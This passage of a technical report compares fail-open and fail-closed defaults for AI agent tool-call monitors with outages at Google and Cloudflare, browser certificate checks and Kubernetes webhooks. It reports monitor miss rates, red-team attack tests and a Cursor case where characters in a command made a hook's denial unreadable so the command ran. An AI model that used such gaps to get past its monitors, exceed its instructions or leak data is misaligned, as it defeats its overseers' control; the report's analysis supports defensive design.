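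For example, after `{"decision": "`, the decoder might permit only tokens that begin "allow", "deny" or "ask". The model then can't write "refuse", nor can it start its output with a greeting or a code fence. According to *ExtractBench* (Ferguson and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer this as a structured output mode.

Constrained decoding improves formatting. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) tested it on 100 instructions, each with a schema and a correct answer. For every model, enforcing the full schema worked significantly better than enforcing only JSON's grammar, which worked better than no constraint. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) found that the technique stopped small models from making structural errors, but they still made errors of meaning, to an extent that depended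 on their size.

However, a decoder can enforce only the schema features it supports. JSONSchemaBench, a 2025 benchmark by Geng and colleagues, tested six constrained decoding tools on about 10,000 schemas from real software, and Verma reports that the tools varied substantially in which features they supported. *ExtractBench* likewise found that each of the three companies supports only part of JSON Schema. With a 369-field schema for financial filings, no model produced a valid result, with or without structured output. A verdict is much smaller, so these limits probably matter little unless its schema contains unusual conditions.

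Constrained decoding also doesn't guarantee a complete reply. Even if every token follows the schema, the reply can stop halfway because the model reached its output limit or the connection dropped. A safety check may also block the request before the model writes anything. The runtime still needs a rule for missing and incomplete verdicts.

Constraining a model's output can also make the content worse. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) compared ordinary JSON output with constrained output. In an extreme case, Hermes-4-405B's first-attempt accuracy fell from 92.5% to 35.0% under constraints. Averaged over all models, first-attempt accuracy fell from 94.8% to 92.9% for records of users and from 81.9% to 78.6% for orders, but rose from 18.6% to 21.9% for companies. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which simple forms of constrained decoding led models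 toward answers with correct syntax but poorer content.

The main risk of restricting a monitor's output to permitted words is that the decoder can force a verdict the model would not otherwise have written. If the model would have written "refuse", the decoder replaces it with a permitted word, which is probably but not certainly "deny". A strict, fail-closed runtime would have rejected "refuse" and blocked the call, but with the restriction it receives a valid reply and no sign that the word was changed.

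### The price of leaning toward denial

Anthropic's tests of auto mode give some idea of the drawbacks of denying more readily. The classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, which resembles Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. Its first stage goes further. It decides without any reasoning and is instructed to "err on the side of blocking." The second stage then reconsiders what the first flagged.

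| | Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real tool calls | Missed cases of an agent exceeding its instructions, out of 52 | Missed attempts to leak data, out of 1,000 artificial ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first stage alone would have interrupted harmless work about 21 times as often, but would have missed less than half as many dangerous actions. Anthropic chose the lower interruption rate. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true figure could be considerably higher or lower. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

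Anthropic also tried giving the classifier only the agent's tool calls, without the user's messages. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that users had plainly asked for, which suggests that a monitor needs the user's messages if it denies every action it can't connect to a request.

A wrong denial does less harm if the agent can continue. In auto mode, Claude Code tells the agent that it blocked the action, and the agent usually finds another way. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, the classifier denied at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. If each denial had ended the session, few people would have kept auto mode on.

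Later tests used deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterward. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent through hostile content succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in `bypassPermissions` mode, so most of the resistance came from the models rather than the check.

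All these tests measure how a monitor judges actions, not what happens when its reply is malformed. The errors in the table are wrong verdicts, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the classifier's reply fails to parse.

### What happens if the user has to decide

When a runtime fails open and the call goes to a permission prompt, the user becomes the only check. Anthropic tested this check with 1,053 paid testers who thought they were in an ordinary coding study. Partway through, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command.

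The testers rejected the commands 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells auto mode, and people may be more careful with their own projects than in a test environment. Still, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in normal work.

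A quarter of interactive sessions start in `bypassPermissions` mode, where a call that falls through to the ordinary permission rules almost always runs without a prompt. These figures weaken the argument that failing open is safe because those rules still apply.

### How much the default matters

None of these studies compares failing open with failing closed after an unreadable verdict, but Anthropic's figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose that 1% of verdicts are unreadable, an invented rate, and that this happens equally often for harmless and dangerous actions. Suppose also that the runtime doesn't retry, and that a call runs whenever the check fails open. With auto mode's rates of 0.4% for wrongly blocked actions and 17% for missed ones, the results would be:

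| Default | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-closed | 1.4% | 16.8% |
| Fail-open | 0.4% | 17.8% |

Failing closed would more than triple the interruptions but prevent only a small share of the dangerous actions, because wrong verdicts let through far more dangerous actions than unreadable verdicts do. On these assumptions, a vendor could reasonably care more about improving verdicts than about the default. Retrying would shrink both effects, since Anthropic says a second attempt usually succeeds.

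The calculation holds only if unreadable verdicts occur at random, and they may not. When the separate safety check refuses auto mode's request, the cause is something already in the conversation, and Anthropic warns that the same content will trigger the refusal again. If auto mode failed open in that case, one suspicious passage could switch off the check for later actions in the session. Those may be the actions that most need checking, and the 1% in the example would then be a poor estimate of the risk.

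## Outages and gaps in other systems that had to choose a failure default

Cloud providers, browsers and server clusters have checked requests before acting on them for longer than coding agents have. In 2025, Google and Cloudflare both had worldwide outages because a component that handled customers' requests crashed on bad data, and both then promised to fail open more often. Browsers had the opposite problem because for years they skipped a security check whenever no answer arrived, so an attacker could often avoid the check by blocking the answer. Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of machines, lets administrators choose whether to fail open or fail closed.

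### Blank fields at Google Cloud

Google's Service Control system checks that requests to the company's cloud services are authorized and within the customer's quota. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full Google's incident report explaining how this system failed.

On May 29, 2025, Google added a quota check to Service Control. Google released the code region by region to catch faults early, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none did during the release. On June 12, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy with unintended blank fields entered the database, which copied it around the world within seconds. The new code had no error handling for blank fields, so Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

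Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty code within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In one large region, recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because the restarting programs overloaded the database they all depended on. Some products took longer. The outage also disabled the system Google uses to report outages, so Google's first notice appeared about an hour late.

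Google promised to restructure Service Control so that it "fails open" and can still serve requests if one check fails. This makes sense for the quota check that crashed, since skipping it for an hour would at worst let some customers use more than their share. But Service Control also checks authorization, and skipping that could expose a customer's data. Google doesn't specify which checks the promise covers.

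### An oversized file at Cloudflare

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for other companies' websites. Its Bot Management module scores how likely each request is to come from a program rather than a person, and website owners can block requests based on the score. The module relies on a file listing the traits, or features, that its model considers, and Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes.

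On November 18, 2025, a change to database permissions caused the query behind this file to return duplicate rows, according to Cloudflare (2025). The module had room for 200 features and normally used about 60, but the new file contained more than 200. Cloudflare's newer proxy, the program that passes traffic between visitors and websites, crashed and returned errors. At first only part of the database had the change, so good and bad files alternated. The network kept recovering and failing again, which led engineers to suspect an attack.

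The outage, Cloudflare's worst since 2019, began at about 11:20 UTC. By 14:30 engineers had stopped distributing new files, restored an earlier one and restarted the proxy, and most traffic was flowing again. The last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published a month later, gives a shorter period of significant failures, about two hours and ten minutes.

Some customers were still on an older proxy, which kept running with the same bad file. It returned no errors but gave every request a score of zero. Websites whose rules blocked suspected bots treated this fallback as a real score, so they also blocked many real visitors.

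A second outage, on December 5, affected about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic for 25 minutes. Cloudflare (2025) traces it to an urgent effort to protect customers from a flaw in React, a popular web framework. Engineers switched off an internal testing tool that didn't support the new protection. This made the proxy skip a rule, and later code failed when it tried to use the rule's missing result. This time the error affected the older proxy, not the newer one.

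### What Cloudflare and Google changed

In its report on the November outage, Cloudflare promised to review how its proxy handles errors but didn't mention failing open. In the December report, it said it would replace "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" so that, when a configuration file is corrupt or too large, the system logs the error and either returns to a known good state or fails open, passing traffic without a score. It said some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed.

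The policy was less sweeping by May 2026, when Cloudflare described the finished work. Its systems now try to "fail stale" by keeping the last configuration that worked. If there isn't one, they fail open or closed depending on whether a reduced service is better than none. Cloudflare chose to fail open for bot scores.

During the November outage, most people couldn't log in to company applications through Cloudflare Access, and every failed attempt ended at an error page. Cloudflare points out that none of these attempts reached the application and that people who had already signed in could keep working. In its plans, Cloudflare doesn't suggest letting people in without a login when the check fails.

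In a later Google outage, on February 27, 2026, a configuration change disrupted a safety filtering service that supports all Gemini models, according to Google Cloud (2026). For almost two hours, many customers who called the models through Google's cloud received overload errors. Google restored the old configuration, added capacity and promised better validation and alerts. It had promised to make Service Control fail open, but it didn't promise that for the filter. It also doesn't describe the filter as failing closed, or say whether any requests went through unfiltered.

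### Crashing on bad data and rejecting it

The programs in the 2025 outages stopped when their input was wrong. Google's new code crashed because it didn't check for blank fields. A strict parser would have rejected the policy before Service Control used it, so that crash isn't evidence against strict parsing.

Cloudflare's newer proxy checked the file and correctly found that it had too many features. It then called `unwrap`, a Rust method that crashes the program if the previous step failed. Rejecting the file and continuing to use the previous one would have been just as strict, and traffic would have continued.

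Cloudflare blames both its outages on "code that assumed inputs would always be valid". Its engineering rules now forbid `unwrap` outside tests and build scripts, and require each service to check that the systems it depends on are in an expected state before it processes anything. The company had already decided to treat configuration files it generates with the same suspicion as files from users. So it became stricter about its own data and more willing to let traffic through. These policies are compatible because a service can reject a bad file and still let through the requests that depend on it.

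Rejecting bad data cleanly doesn't always prevent an outage. If Service Control had rejected the blank policy and then refused every request because it had no valid policy, Google's customers would have noticed little difference. Cloudflare's remedy works because an earlier file usually exists. An agent runtime could likewise keep an earlier version of its hook configuration, but it would have no earlier verdict to fall back on for a command the monitor has never seen.

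### How a required check reduces availability

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes the choice between failing open and failing closed as a trade-off between security and reliability. Applying an urgent security patch involves the same trade-off, since it closes a hole but may break something. Cloudflare's December outage began with work on such a patch.

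The argument for failing open is partly arithmetic. Suppose a service works 99.99% of the time, which allows about 4 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Now add a required check that works 99.9% of the time and fails closed. If the two fail independently, requests succeed only when both are working:

0.9999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.9989

If the check fails closed, downtime rises to about 48 minutes a month, almost all of it caused by the check. If it fails open, downtime stays at 4 minutes, but requests go unchecked for about 43 minutes. GitHub makes a version of this argument for letting Copilot proceed when a hook times out.

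Running several copies of the check helps only if they don't all fail together. Open Policy Agent's *Failing Closed*, a guide to the Kubernetes policy tool Gatekeeper, warns that copies may share a machine, a network switch or a power supply. Google and Cloudflare had many copies, but the same bad data reached all of them within minutes.

As with unreadable verdicts, the 43 unchecked minutes are more dangerous if an attacker can cause the failure.

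### Browser checks that an attacker could block

A website proves its identity with a certificate from a certificate authority, an organization that browsers trust. If someone steals the website's private key, the authority can revoke the certificate before it expires, but browsers have to find out. One way is the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which the browser asks the authority about the certificate while connecting to the website. If no answer arrived, most browsers continued as if the certificate were valid, a policy called soft-fail.

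Browsers had practical reasons not to insist on an answer. If they had insisted, a failure at one authority could have made every website with its certificates unreachable. Hotel and airport networks also caused trouble, because they often block everything except the login page until the user logs in, and the browser may need to check a certificate to open that page.

Critics argued that soft-fail gave little protection against an active attacker. To impersonate a website with a stolen certificate, an attacker usually has to intercept the victim's traffic, and anyone who can do that can probably block the OCSP request too. In 2012 Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome at Google, compared the check to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. The objection is weaker if the attacker has diverted traffic meant for one website but doesn't control the victim's connection, because the OCSP request can still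 get through.

OCSP also slowed connections and revealed to the authority which websites people visited. Browsers have largely replaced it with revocation data they download in advance. Chrome has used a short list of important revocations since 2012. In 2025, Mozilla added CRLite to Firefox, which compresses a far more complete set of revocations into a small download. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, shut down its OCSP service that August and now publishes lists of revoked certificates instead. It also offers certificates that last only about six days, so a stolen one soon becomes useless even if nobody revokes it.

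A downloaded list may be a few hours out of date, but it still works when one request is blocked. This approach resembles Cloudflare's policy of failing stale. It can work for an agent's fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden commands, but not for a monitor that has to judge each new command in context.

Soft-fail is less obviously hopeless between an agent runtime and its monitor than in a browser, because an outsider who influences the agent's command usually can't block the connection. But the outsider may not need to. In one Cursor report, characters in the command itself made the hook's denial unreadable, and the command ran.

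### "Fail" and "Ignore" in Kubernetes

People change a Kubernetes cluster by sending requests to its API server, for example to start a program or add a machine. An administrator can have the server call an admission webhook, a web service that examines each request before the server stores the change. Mutating webhooks can modify the request, while validating webhooks only accept or reject it. Admission webhooks are similar to hooks that check an agent's tool calls.

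According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, a webhook must return the request's identifier and a field called `allowed`, set to true or false. The format has no value for abstaining. If the webhook returns an error or takes too long, the server follows a setting called `failurePolicy`. "Fail" rejects the request, and "Ignore" lets it continue.

The server also counts rejections by cause, so administrators can see whether a webhook denied the requests or the webhook itself failed. In the documentation's sample data, an invalid response counts as a failed call, which suggests that the failure policy applies to unreadable replies as well as missing ones.

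Kubernetes' *Deprecated API Migration Guide* records that the default failure policy changed from "Ignore" to "Fail" in version 1 of the webhook configuration format, which arrived with Kubernetes 1.16. The same version cut the default time limit from 30 seconds to 10. Kubernetes 1.22 stopped supporting the older format. The guide gives no reason for the new default. Someone who moved an old configuration file to the new format without specifying a policy would have switched from failing open to failing closed.

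People who work with Kubernetes disagree about whether to reject a request ("Fail") or allow it ("Ignore") when the webhook that checks it fails. Kubernetes (2022) notes that failing closed stops attackers from bypassing a check by disabling it, but can disrupt the cluster. It suggests "Fail" for critical checks and "Ignore" for less critical ones. Open Policy Agent made "Ignore" the default in Gatekeeper 3.17 and relied on later audits to find anything that got through. *Lesson in Kubelings*, a training exercise from iximiuz Labs, recommends "Ignore" unless the webhook is demonstrably more reliable than what it guards.

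Gatekeeper's approach depends on forbidden objects staying in the cluster, where an audit can find them and an administrator can remove them. An audit of an agent's tool calls could find a record of a deleted folder in the log but couldn't restore the folder.

### Avoiding a lockout

A webhook that fails closed can prevent its own repair. Open Policy Agent describes a cluster that loses all its machines, including those running Gatekeeper. Someone tries to add a new machine, but the API server can't accept it without a response from Gatekeeper, which can't run until the cluster has a machine. The iximiuz exercise generalizes a real case of this kind from Jetstack, a Kubernetes consultancy, and describes every step leading to the deadlock as "individually reasonable."

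Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* gives advice on avoiding this:

- Exclude the part of the cluster where the webhook itself runs, and avoid checking essential system components.
- Don't let two webhooks check each other, or let a webhook check a network or storage component it needs.
- Keep the time limit short and run several copies of the webhook.
- Introduce a mutating webhook with "Ignore" in a test area, then extend it gradually.
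- Let mutating webhooks fail open, and use a validating check to enforce the rules on the final result.

The last recommendation avoids choosing one default for everything. If a mutating webhook that adds a required security setting fails, requests that already have the setting still succeed, and the validating check rejects those that lack it. Kubernetes also recommends using rules that run inside the API server where possible. These rules don't depend on a network reply from a separate web service.

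If a lockout happens anyway, an administrator can delete the webhook's configuration. This always works because Kubernetes doesn't call webhooks for changes to webhook configurations. But the same exemption lets anyone with sufficient privileges remove a critical check, as *KEP-5793*, a Kubernetes design proposal, points out.

The proposal would let operators keep some checks in files that nobody can change through the API server. The server parses these files strictly, rejecting duplicate or unknown fields. If a file is invalid at startup, the server has no earlier rules to use, so it fails closed by refusing to start. If someone later introduces an error, the server logs it and keeps using the previous valid rules. Copilot, by contrast, discards all the hooks in a settings file if one entry is malformed.

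According to Cloudflare, security systems kept its engineers from some of the tools they needed to fix its 2025 outages. In November, many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page depended on a Cloudflare service that was down. The company has since created backup access for 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practiced using it in April 2026.

A developer can usually recover from a broken hook more easily. If the hook blocks every edit by the agent, the agent can't repair the hook's script, but the developer can fix it in an ordinary editor. This is harder if an administrator controls the hook or the agent runs in the cloud.

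### The stakes of an agent's tool call

A default that is sensible in one system can be reckless in another, because the consequences of a wrong block and a skipped check differ so much between systems.

| Check | If it wrongly blocks | If the system skips it | Who can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's bot score | Websites around the world show errors | Some bots get through | Mainly Cloudflare's engineers |
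| Google's quota check | Cloud services fail in every region | Some customers exceed their quotas | Google's engineers |
| Certificate revocation | People can't open a website | An attacker may impersonate the website | Hardly anyone, since users can't tell why no answer came |
| Kubernetes admission | Nobody can make the changes it covers | A forbidden object enters the cluster, where an audit may find it | An administrator |
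| A monitor for tool calls | One agent can't act, or many if they share a monitor | Anything from a test run to deleted files or leaked data | The developer, if present |

Cloudflare and Google had a strong case for failing open because a block affected a huge number of people and the skipped check protected little in comparison. By contrast, if a script that checks one developer's agent fails closed, one person may have to fix a path or restart a program, and the agent can sometimes work on something else in the meantime.

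The consequences of skipping the check depend on the command. Running `npm test` without a verdict probably does no harm. But repairing the monitor an hour later can't undo deleting files that have no backup or sending a password to a stranger. The runtime often can't tell which kind of command it has, because it relies on the monitor to make that judgment.

Whether anyone is watching affects both fail-open and fail-closed defaults. A developer at the keyboard can approve a harmless call after the monitor fails, or stop a dangerous one if a permission prompt appears. When an agent works overnight, nobody is there to do either.

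The availability argument becomes stronger as more agents depend on one monitor. A company-wide monitoring service that fails closed could stop every developer's agent at once, and a vendor's shared classifier could stop agents at many companies. If engineers also use agents to repair outages, a monitor affected by the outage could block the repair commands.
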